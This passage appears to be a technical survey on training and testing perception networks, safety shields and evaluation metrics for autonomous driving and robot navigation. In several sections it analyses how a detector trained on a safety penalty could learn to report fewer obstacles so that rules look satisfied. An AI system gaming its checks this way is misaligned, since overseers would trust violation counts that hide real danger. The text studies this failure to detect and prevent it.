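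The labelled nines in the training data didn't prevent this, presumably because the network could distinguish an ordinary 9 from an upside-down 6. A pedestrian detector trained with the rule "If a pedestrian is ahead, brake" could fail in the same way, because the rule has the same logical form. Labelled pedestrians in clear weather may not stop the network from learning to output "no pedestrian" when one is ahead in fog.

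Takemura and Inoue's method ties each network output to one statement in the rules and pushes that output towards true or false, so the network can't satisfy a rule with in-between values. They acknowledge that NeurASP also ties outputs to single statements, so this feature can't be the whole explanation. Their method still treated the condition as false for most upside-down sixes. On a second digit dataset, it recognised only 42.4% of sixes, compared with 56.6% for DeepStochLog.

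### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also obey a rule by giving the rule's concepts the wrong meaning, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Each training image is labeled with the correct decision, stop or go, but not with whether it shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian always makes the correct decision. More data doesn't help, even if it covers every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the rule treats the two concepts identically.

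The error becomes dangerous when a different rule uses the same concepts. For example, a rule may let an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, but what the network labels a "red light" could be a pedestrian. A verification tool that checks whether the car always stops for pedestrians would also check the wrong thing. High confidence does not rule out the error, since Marconato and colleagues report that these networks tend to be confident even about concepts they have confused. A probabilistic shield would then receive a wrong input with a probability close to 1.

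Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable remedy, but it takes a lot of work. It takes less work to label a few examples of each concept and train the network to classify new images by their similarity to those examples, which works if the concepts form distinct clusters. Training on a second task can also help if its rule treats the confused concepts differently, as the ambulance rule does. Another option is to train several networks that satisfy the rules in different ways. Their predictions will differ on concepts that the rules don't determine, which shows which concepts need labels.

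A designer can look for some shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a logic solver to list every assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules. In one example, four network outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and last to add up to 3 and the middle two to add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, and only one is correct. Fixing the meaning of the second output leaves two assignments, and fixing the first output as well leaves only the correct one. (The paper gives four assignments after the first fix, which is the count if two outputs may share a digit.)

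When the solver finds shortcuts, a second program adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains. The general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules. The analysis also covers only consistent changes of meaning, so it can't predict whether a detector will miss a particular pedestrian in the rain.

More shortcuts are possible when the network learns the rules as well as the concepts, as in a driving system with a neural planner. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The network can reduce each digit to 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtract the second from the first. If the training data never places an even digit before an odd one, this gives the right answer for every training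 pair, but the missing combination gives −1, which stands for neither odd nor even. In the paper's experiments, remedies that work with fixed rules often failed when the network also learned the rules.

### Tests in reinforcement learning

Marconato and colleagues describe reasoning shortcuts as relatively underexplored in reinforcement learning. The closest study is *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), in which an agent moves around a grid and receives images of it. The agent is given the rule that defines the task, such as visiting the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, but not which item each image shows. It learns what the images show by fitting the rewards the rule predicts to the rewards it received.

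If a task requires both a pickaxe and a gem before the door, an agent that swaps their meanings performs just as well on that task, because it still distinguishes all the items that matter. Marconato and colleagues report that task rules common in this field allow an extremely high number of such shortcuts. The agent can fail when a new task uses the same symbols, for example one that requires only the gem.

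*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses the same method to train an agent for many tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't train the whole system at once, because the step that tracks progress through the rule doesn't accept probabilities as inputs. The network therefore learns to recognise symbols from a separate training signal.

In both studies, the symbol network learns to predict rewards that the environment has already given, much as NEUPRO learns to match safety labels, so making the rule look satisfied does not lower its training loss. A direct test would train a detector on a penalty computed from its own output and count how many real obstacles it stopped reporting. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the evidence for this failure in reinforcement learning consists of the derivation and the supervised results.

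### Comparing the remedies

Five changes to the training set-up can protect a detector:

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive to report fewer obstacles | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Score the rules on the true state | Removes it | A simulator or labels |
| Add a supervised perception loss | Opposes it | Labels and a large enough weight |
| Stop the gradient before perception | Blocks it | Labels, if perception is to keep learning |
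| Freeze perception | Blocks it | A detector that is already good enough |
| Give the check its own detector | Removes it, if the reward doesn't train the second detector | More computation and a second source of information |

**Computing rule penalties from the true state** is the most direct solution, because missing an obstacle then lowers the penalty only if it makes the drive safer. This can still reward a detector for reporting pedestrians as closer than they are, because the error compensates for a planner that brakes late. The car may become safer, but another check that uses the same positions would have wrong inputs.

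**A supervised perception loss** works only if its weight is large enough. On an image with a real obstacle, the usual loss is $-\mu \log p$, where $\mu$ is the weight. Its slope is $-\mu/p$, which pushes $p$ up, while the safety loss pushes $p$ down. If the car accelerates half the time and the safety coefficient is 1, the two forces balance at

$$p = \frac{\mu}{0.45\,(1+\mu)},$$

as long as this is below 1. With a weight of 0.05, the network would end up giving a real obstacle a probability of only 0.11. With a weight of 0.5, the figure is 0.74, and the weight has to reach about 0.82 before training moves $p$ all the way to 1. If the car always accelerates, the required weight is 9. The perception loss therefore needs the most weight when the policy is most reckless, which is likely to be early in training.

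A stop-gradient between perception and the rest of the system avoids this balancing problem. The policy and the rule check can use the perception output without changing it, while the supervised loss can still train the perception network. However, a stop-gradient only blocks signals that pass backwards through the output. If training samples the detector's boxes and rewards them directly, as in a plain policy gradient, the designer has to change the reward instead.

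**Freezing perception** is simpler and needs no extra labels, but the detector can't adapt to new situations that the policy encounters. Freezing only the last layer isn't enough. Chaybouti and colleagues froze the part of their detector that outputs box sizes and trained the rest. The size predictions still became steadily more certain during training, because the layers feeding that part kept changing. This appears to have helped in their case, but a safety loss could make a frozen layer's output worse in the same way.

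If the later check has its own detector, the task reward can shape the planner's detector freely. The two detectors must not make the same mistakes, so a copy trained on the same images offers limited protection, and a detector that uses a different sensor is better.

### JESSI

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* directly compares joint training, a stop-gradient and freezing in a robot navigation system called JESSI. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner. Its perception network uses the last five scans to identify up to ten possible people, each with a confidence score and an estimated position and velocity. The policy receives these estimates, including their uncertainty, together with features from the latest scan.

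In all three versions, the perception network first learned from the simulator's true positions for about 20 hours. The policy then imitated an existing planner for about ten minutes before training with PPO for about seven hours. During PPO, the supervised perception loss, with a weight of 0.05, kept training perception in the joint and stop-gradient versions. The PPO loss changed perception only in the joint version.

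The reward pays 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. It also subtracts a small amount when the robot comes within 20 centimetres of someone. The tests used between one and ten people. The first setting had nine kinds of scenario, including corridors and doorways, and the second was more open. "Distance kept" is the share of the route on which the robot stayed more than 50 centimetres from everyone:

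| Setting and version | Success | Distance kept | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, joint | 94.2% | 90.1% | 18.25 s |
| First, stop-gradient | 94.9% | 88.2% | 17.88 s |
| First, frozen | 95.1% | 87.9% | 18.03 s |
| Second, joint | 99.9% | 89.7% | 20.55 s |
| Second, stop-gradient | 99.8% | 87.5% | 19.82 s |
| Second, frozen | 100.0% | 87.9% | 19.73 s |

Joint training kept the robot at a comfortable distance for about two percentage points more of the route in both settings. The jointly trained robot was also slightly slower and, in the first setting, succeeded slightly less often, mostly because more runs exceeded the time limit. These differences are small, and the tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

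The paper's comparison suggests that the PPO signal improved social behaviour more than the supervised perception signal, which the paper credits. The stop-gradient version had the same supervised loss but kept its distance no better overall than the frozen version.

The results don't show whether joint training made perception more accurate, because the paper doesn't report perception accuracy for the three versions. The network may have learned to concentrate on the people who mattered most. Or it may have learned to place people closer than they were, which would also make the robot keep its distance. Comparing the estimated positions with the true ones would distinguish these explanations.

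JESSI also doesn't test whether a network learns to stop reporting obstacles. Its penalties depend on the simulator's distances to people, so failing to detect someone doesn't lower the penalty. The comparison suggests that a task signal can be used to train a perception model without obvious harm when the reward uses the true state and training keeps a supervised loss.

The same tests support giving a safety check its own information. Before each move, JESSI uses the raw laser scan to limit the robot's allowed speeds and turns so that its next position doesn't overlap anything the scanner has measured. This works even if the perception network misses a person. Adding the check and a new way of choosing actions to a simpler neural policy reduced collisions with obstacles from 12.6% to 1.5% of runs in the first setting, but increased timeouts from 0.9% to 5.4%.

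In the second setting, the obstacles were people standing still, and the perception network sometimes failed to recognise them as people. SARL, an older navigation policy that relied entirely on the network's list of people, hit a person in 20% of runs. JESSI hit no one, which the paper attributes to its use of the scan as a second source of information.

### The case for letting the task shape perception

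A drawback of protecting perception from the task signal is that a network trained only on labels learns only what the labels describe. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which presents a simulator for training robots, argues that training directly from images lets a robot use details of shape and space that a short list of positions leaves out. A common alternative is to train a "teacher" policy on the true state and a "student" policy to imitate it from images. The student then has to copy decisions based on information that its images don't always contain, which is especially difficult when something blocks the camera.

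*Isaac Lab* reports that robots trained from images have also learned to move around to gather visual information their task requires. A policy with a frozen detector can still learn this because it can move the camera, but the detector can't learn to extract new kinds of information from the resulting views.

These advantages are strongest when perception feeds a single policy and no other component relies on the meaning of its outputs. If a shield or rule checker uses the same outputs, dividing the network is a useful compromise. The task signal can shape general visual features for the policy, while a separate network with its own layers learns the obstacle report from labels alone. Sharing layers would save computation but would let the task signal change the report indirectly, as happened with the frozen part of Chaybouti and colleagues' detector.

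### Shields that allow for perception error

Even a well-trained detector makes mistakes, and a shield can allow for them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to replace the detector's single best guess with a set of possible states. This set is guaranteed to contain the true state with at least a chosen probability, $1-\alpha$.

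The designer runs the finished network on labelled *calibration* images that it hasn't trained on. Suppose the network gave the true state a probability of at least 0.04 in 95% of these images. For a new image, the set includes every state that the network gives a probability of at least 0.04. (The exact method makes a small correction for the number of calibration images.) The shield allows an action only if it would be safe enough in every state in the set.

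In the earlier obstacle example, the network gave a real obstacle a probability of only 0.05, and the probabilistic shield calculated that accelerating was about 96% safe. With the threshold above, the conformal prediction set still includes the obstacle, so a shield that uses it would block accelerating.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to follow the centre line of an airport taxiway. The network classified each camera image into one of 15 combinations of position and direction. Raising the guaranteed probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also produced larger sets of states. At 95%, the robot could complete more runs than with an ordinary shield that used only the network's best guess. At the higher levels it often completed fewer, because sometimes no action was safe for every state in a set and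 the robot got stuck.

The guarantee applies to one image at a time, so it is weaker over a whole run. If errors were independent, a 95% guarantee would give only a 21% chance that all the sets in a 30-step run contained the true state, and a 99.5% guarantee would give an 86% chance. The guarantee is also an average over all images. If pedestrians appear in 1% of images, a detector could miss every pedestrian and still meet a 99% guarantee.

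The calibration images must also resemble those the agent encounters while the shield is running. This is difficult because the shield changes the agent's actions, and therefore what it encounters. Scarbro and colleagues suggest alternating between running the shielded agent and recalibrating on the images it collects, but they leave this procedure, and a safety guarantee for the whole run, to future work.

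### What retraining does to the guarantee

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) distinguish two changes that can invalidate a conformal guarantee. A new driving policy changes how often the car encounters each situation. A new environment can change how often the detector makes a mistake in a given situation.

The shield estimates a separate error rate for each true state, so a new policy doesn't change these rates. If a detector misses 10 pedestrians in 200 labelled images, its miss rate on similar images is probably between about 2% and 9%. The shield keeps the whole range and accounts for the worst value in it.

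Their worked example can be put in terms of a road that is either clear or blocked. Before the next image, the probability that the road is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "clear" with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the road is clear, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is blocked. After a report of "clear", the lowest possible probability that the road is clear is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.54,$$

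and the highest is 0.87. If accelerating requires a probability of at least 0.6, the shield blocks it, because the worst case falls short.

Scarbro and Mangal report that their shields improved safety in four simulated tasks. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version that samples possible beliefs doesn't have the same guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges.

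Retraining the perception network can break that condition because it changes the error rates. If a mixed reward raised the miss rate for pedestrians from 5% to 15%, the shield would still be built for a miss rate of at most 9% and would allow actions that are too risky. A conformal shield has the same problem, since its threshold depends on the probabilities the old network produced. Even higher average accuracy doesn't preserve either guarantee, because the errors may have moved to different situations.

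The designer therefore has to recalibrate after every change to the perception network, with labelled images that were not used in the retraining. If the network has learned to report obstacles as absent, calibration with enough images of obstacles should reveal a higher miss rate, or produce conformal sets so large that the car can hardly move. A network that keeps training while the car drives would need constant recalibration, so it is more practical to finish training the network, freeze it, and then calibrate the shield on images collected with the current policy. If only the policy changes later, a conformal shield would need new calibration, but a shield based on separate error rates for each state would not.

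## Testing task success and rule compliance

The mixed reward is a poor test score, because a gain on the task can hide additional violations. Suppose a success earns 1 point, an episode with a violation loses 0.5 points, and testers run two systems for 100 episodes each:

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 90 | 72 |
| Episodes with a violation | 40 | 4 |
| Average mixed reward | 0.70 | 0.70 |
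| Successful episodes without a violation | 55 | 69 |

The scores are equal, although A breaks the rule ten times as often. If an earlier version of A had succeeded 60 times with 10 violations, it would have scored 0.55. The rise to 0.70 would have looked like progress even though violations had quadrupled. The ranking also depends on the penalty weight, since B scores higher at any weight above 0.5 and A scores higher at any weight below it. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark based on industrial planning problems, therefore begins by listing every algorithm that no other algorithm beats on both reward and violations. Both A and B would be on that list.

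Multiplying the two scores can instead reward a car for stopping early. CARLA's public leaderboard used to multiply the share of the route completed by a factor below 1 for each infraction. Suppose the factor is 0.5 and a car commits four evenly spaced infractions over a full route. It scores 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if it finishes, but 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 if it stops halfway, after two infractions. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the score can fall as the car completes more of the route, even at a constant infraction rate.

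According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the leaderboard now divides route completion by $1 + \sum_j c_j n_j$, where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight. With a weight of 1, the same car scores 0.20 for finishing and 0.17 for stopping halfway. But each further infraction now lowers the score less than the one before. On a completed route, the first lowers it by 0.50 and the fifth by only 0.03.

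### Success without a violation

A more informative test reports task success, violations and the share of episodes that succeed with no violation, or *safe success rate*. If $S_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ succeeds and $V_i$ is 1 when it contains a violation, the safe success rate over $N$ episodes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,(1 - V_i).$$

Testers have to count safe successes episode by episode, because A's 90% success rate and 40% violation rate are consistent with any safe success rate from 50% to 60%. *SkillHarness* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that operate computers and calls it "completion under policy".

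A model's success rate can be much higher than its rate of success without violations. In NormGym, the best language model completed 95.7% of its goals, but Li and colleagues counted only 55.3% of episodes as full successes without a violation. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies on 97 simulated tasks, such as moving a coffee can with a bottle resting on it. The robots succeeded in 33.7% of attempts but did so safely in only 9.8%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. Every task had a direct but unsafe solution, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

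A low violation rate can mean that a robot rarely gets far enough to break a rule. The policy with the fewest violations in tasks about leaving objects in a safe final position also had the lowest overall success rate, 10.6%. When Luo and colleagues described the specific hazard in the instructions, unsafe successes fell from 23.9% to 16.1% of attempts, but safe successes also fell, from 9.8% to 5.9%.

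Failures need the same division. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, report all four outcomes for robot policies, including these two:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT was not failing because it was cautious, since more than half of its failures included a violation.

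Testers should also report results separately for each rule, because a total can hide a change in the result for the most serious one, such as the higher collision score that Fan and colleagues measured with the mixed reward in clear weather. For each rule, they can report how many episodes included a violation, how long the violations lasted and how severe the worst one was.

Near misses are worth recording too. Lyu and colleagues add a warning zone around each limit and measure how long the robot stays inside it. In one successful attempt to lift a pot, the robot spent 62% of the episode in a warning zone or beyond a limit, but a count of violations would have included only one event, when the robot briefly crossed a distance limit.

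### How many clean episodes are enough

A test with no violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If each episode independently has probability $p$ of a violation, the probability of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes n test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean episodes, the violation rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single violation in 300 episodes raises the 95% bound to about 1.6%.

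Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and also raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies when a rule checker finds no violations, because it may have missed some.

The bound is weaker for each part of a test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups of patients, and it works the same way for types of weather. If 300 clean drives are split equally among six types of weather, each type has 50 drives and a bound of about 6%.

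Repeating a scene also provides less information than testing a new one. Luo and colleagues ran each scene ten times, which shows how much a policy's behaviour varies within a scene but not how it would behave in new scenes.

Comparing two systems takes even more episodes. Testers need about 2,300 episodes per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both systems from the same initial conditions, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) does, removes some of the noise.

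Many published tests are far smaller. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a common protocol of three training runs with 20 test episodes each. Even if all 60 episodes were clean, the bound would be about 5%. A policy counts as safe under this protocol if its average violation score is within the limit. With a limit of 10, a policy could pass with 19 clean episodes and one that scores 200.

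### New training runs, places and rules

Training the same system again with a different random seed can produce a policy that breaks more rules. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests five training runs with 300 episodes each. If all 1,500 episodes had no violations, the 95% upper bound on the average violation rate of those five policies would be 0.2%. But five policies are a small sample of what the training method produces. Even if all five were acceptable, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of future training runs that produce an unacceptable policy would be 45%.

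Results for each seed therefore matter when comparing training methods. Before deployment, the designer should choose one policy and then test it on new episodes, because choosing the policy with the fewest violations in a test partly selects for luck.

The test conditions should also differ from the training conditions. Fan and colleagues used a new map and added fog. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a simulated car at noon in clear weather and tests it in five other conditions, including heavy rain and a wet sunset. *FogDrive* (2026) provides about 660 simulated scenes, each in clear weather and three densities of fog. Only the fog changes within each scene, so testers can attribute a change in detections to it. However, recorded images can't show what would have happened if the car had braked.

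In tests by Lyu and colleagues, changing the layout of a scene reduced safety most, and ordinary rewording of instructions had little effect. As the images got worse, the robots began taking more risks before their safe success rate collapsed. A test that records only success could miss this early warning.

New rules are a harder test because a penalty for breaking one rule does not directly train the agent to obey another. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some norms and tested it on others, its best joint success rate was 13.7%. A designer can start with smaller changes, such as a longer required clearance, and report both the worst and average results.

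### Weighing detection errors by their effect on the plan

Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics processor to test each detector in full simulated drives, and about four minutes to compute measures from recorded data. The time saved makes it attractive to estimate from recordings how much each detection error would affect the car.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds. For each scene, they run the planner once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $\hat o$. Their score, PKL, adds up the differences between the two predictions:

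$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\ \|\ p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat o)\right),$$

where $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position after a delay of $\Delta$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 when it receives a pedestrian's position and 0.1 when the detector misses the pedestrian. With driving on as the only alternative, the difference at that moment is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. Missing a parked car that doesn't affect the plan adds zero.

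To test PKL, Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of detection errors that PKL and a standard detection score ranked differently. In 730 responses about 75 scenes, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time about which error was more dangerous, although some respondents' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

The result depends on the planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) points out that a planner trained on true positions may react differently from one tuned to work with a real detector. In tests by Schreier and colleagues, average precision predicted collisions better than measures of how far errors shift the planned path, possibly because those measures count a one-metre shift the same whether it takes the car towards a truck or an empty lane. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025)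 focuses on dangerous objects and includes how long the detector takes to find them, but it cautions that a good score doesn't guarantee a safe system.

### Probing the planner with hypothetical objects

The hypothetical objects that Pham and colleagues insert into the planner's input can also show where a missed object would matter. If $S$ is the planner's list of objects, $\pi(S)$ is its action, and $o_x$ is a hypothetical object with position and motion $x$, the places that matter are

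$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \ne \pi(S)\}.$$

Their main planner keeps its speed if stopping before the nearest obstacle requires a deceleration below 1 m/s², slows down if it requires between 1 and 3.5 m/s², and brakes hard if it requires more. At 10 m/s, stopping within $d$ metres requires about $50/d$ m/s². On a clear road, a stationary object within 50 metres would change the action. If the car is already slowing for a truck 25 metres ahead, only an object within about 14 metres would change it. If the car is already braking hard, an additional object can't make it brake harder.

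This test can't reveal a false detection that is already making the car brake, so the system also runs its high-resolution check on the detections that led to the current action. It then updates the plan and repeats the process up to three times.

With low-resolution images alone, the planner chose a different action than it did with high-resolution images in 7% to 21% of frames, depending on the dataset. The method corrected 87% to 92% of these differences. It corrected 76% to 87% without the hypothetical objects and only 39% to 44% without checking existing detections.

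Testers can evaluate a detector the same way, by counting only the misses at places where an object would change the action. By a similar measure, the system found 41% to 75% of the labelled objects that required braking but that the low-resolution detector had missed.

An action can agree with a better detector and still be wrong. Against human labels, the high-resolution detector's braking decisions had an F1 score of only 41% to 76%. In 465 simulated drives, the new method caused 3.1 unnecessary hard stops per drive, compared with 4.0 for full high-resolution detection. Preventable collisions occurred in about two drives (0.4%) with the new method and five (1.1%) with full high-resolution detection, too few to tell whether the methods differ.

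### Comparing the check on perceived and true states

The most direct way to test a detector trained on a mixed reward is to run the downstream check on both the detector's output and the true state at each time step. The dangerous disagreement is a *false pass*, where the check finds a violation in the true state but not in the detector's output. A *false alarm* is a violation that the check finds only in the detector's output.

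Testers should compare the detector before and after training on the same recorded images, so that any change comes from the detector. Suppose a recording has 10,000 time steps, and the car is too close to something in 400 of them:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True violations that the check finds | 360 | 240 |
| False passes | 40 | 160 |
| False alarms | 100 | 20 |
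| Violations reported in total | 460 | 260 |
| Time steps where the two checks agree | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Reported violations fall by 43%, although the car's movements are identical. Overall agreement hardly changes, because most time steps are safe and the drop in false alarms offsets most of the increase in false passes. However, the share of true violations that the check misses rises from 10% to 40%. This is a warning sign, because it is the pattern to expect if a detector has learned to lower its penalty by reporting fewer obstacles. A large rise in false alarms would instead suggest that the detector has learned to report objects as closer than they are.

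The same comparison works for a shield's decisions or a planner's actions. The designer should repeat it in simulated drives with the retrained detector, because a car that drives differently encounters new situations. A safer car will encounter fewer dangerous states, so the number of false passes can fall even if the detector misses a larger share of those states. Testers therefore need both the number of false passes per kilometre and the share of true violations that the detector misses.

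This comparison requires the true state, which a simulator provides. On real roads, it requires labelled recordings. A second sensor can replace some of the labels, but it may miss the same objects as the first.

Consecutive time steps aren't independent, so the n in the 3/n bound should count separate encounters, such as one pedestrian crossing the road. The length of each false pass also matters. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) combines a detector's error rates with a model of the controller to calculate the probability that the whole system obeys a rule. Suppose a car has three chances to detect a pedestrian in time to stop, and the detector misses 10% of the time. All three chances fail in 0.1% of encounters if the misses are independent, but in 10% if a pedestrian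 who is missed once is always missed again.
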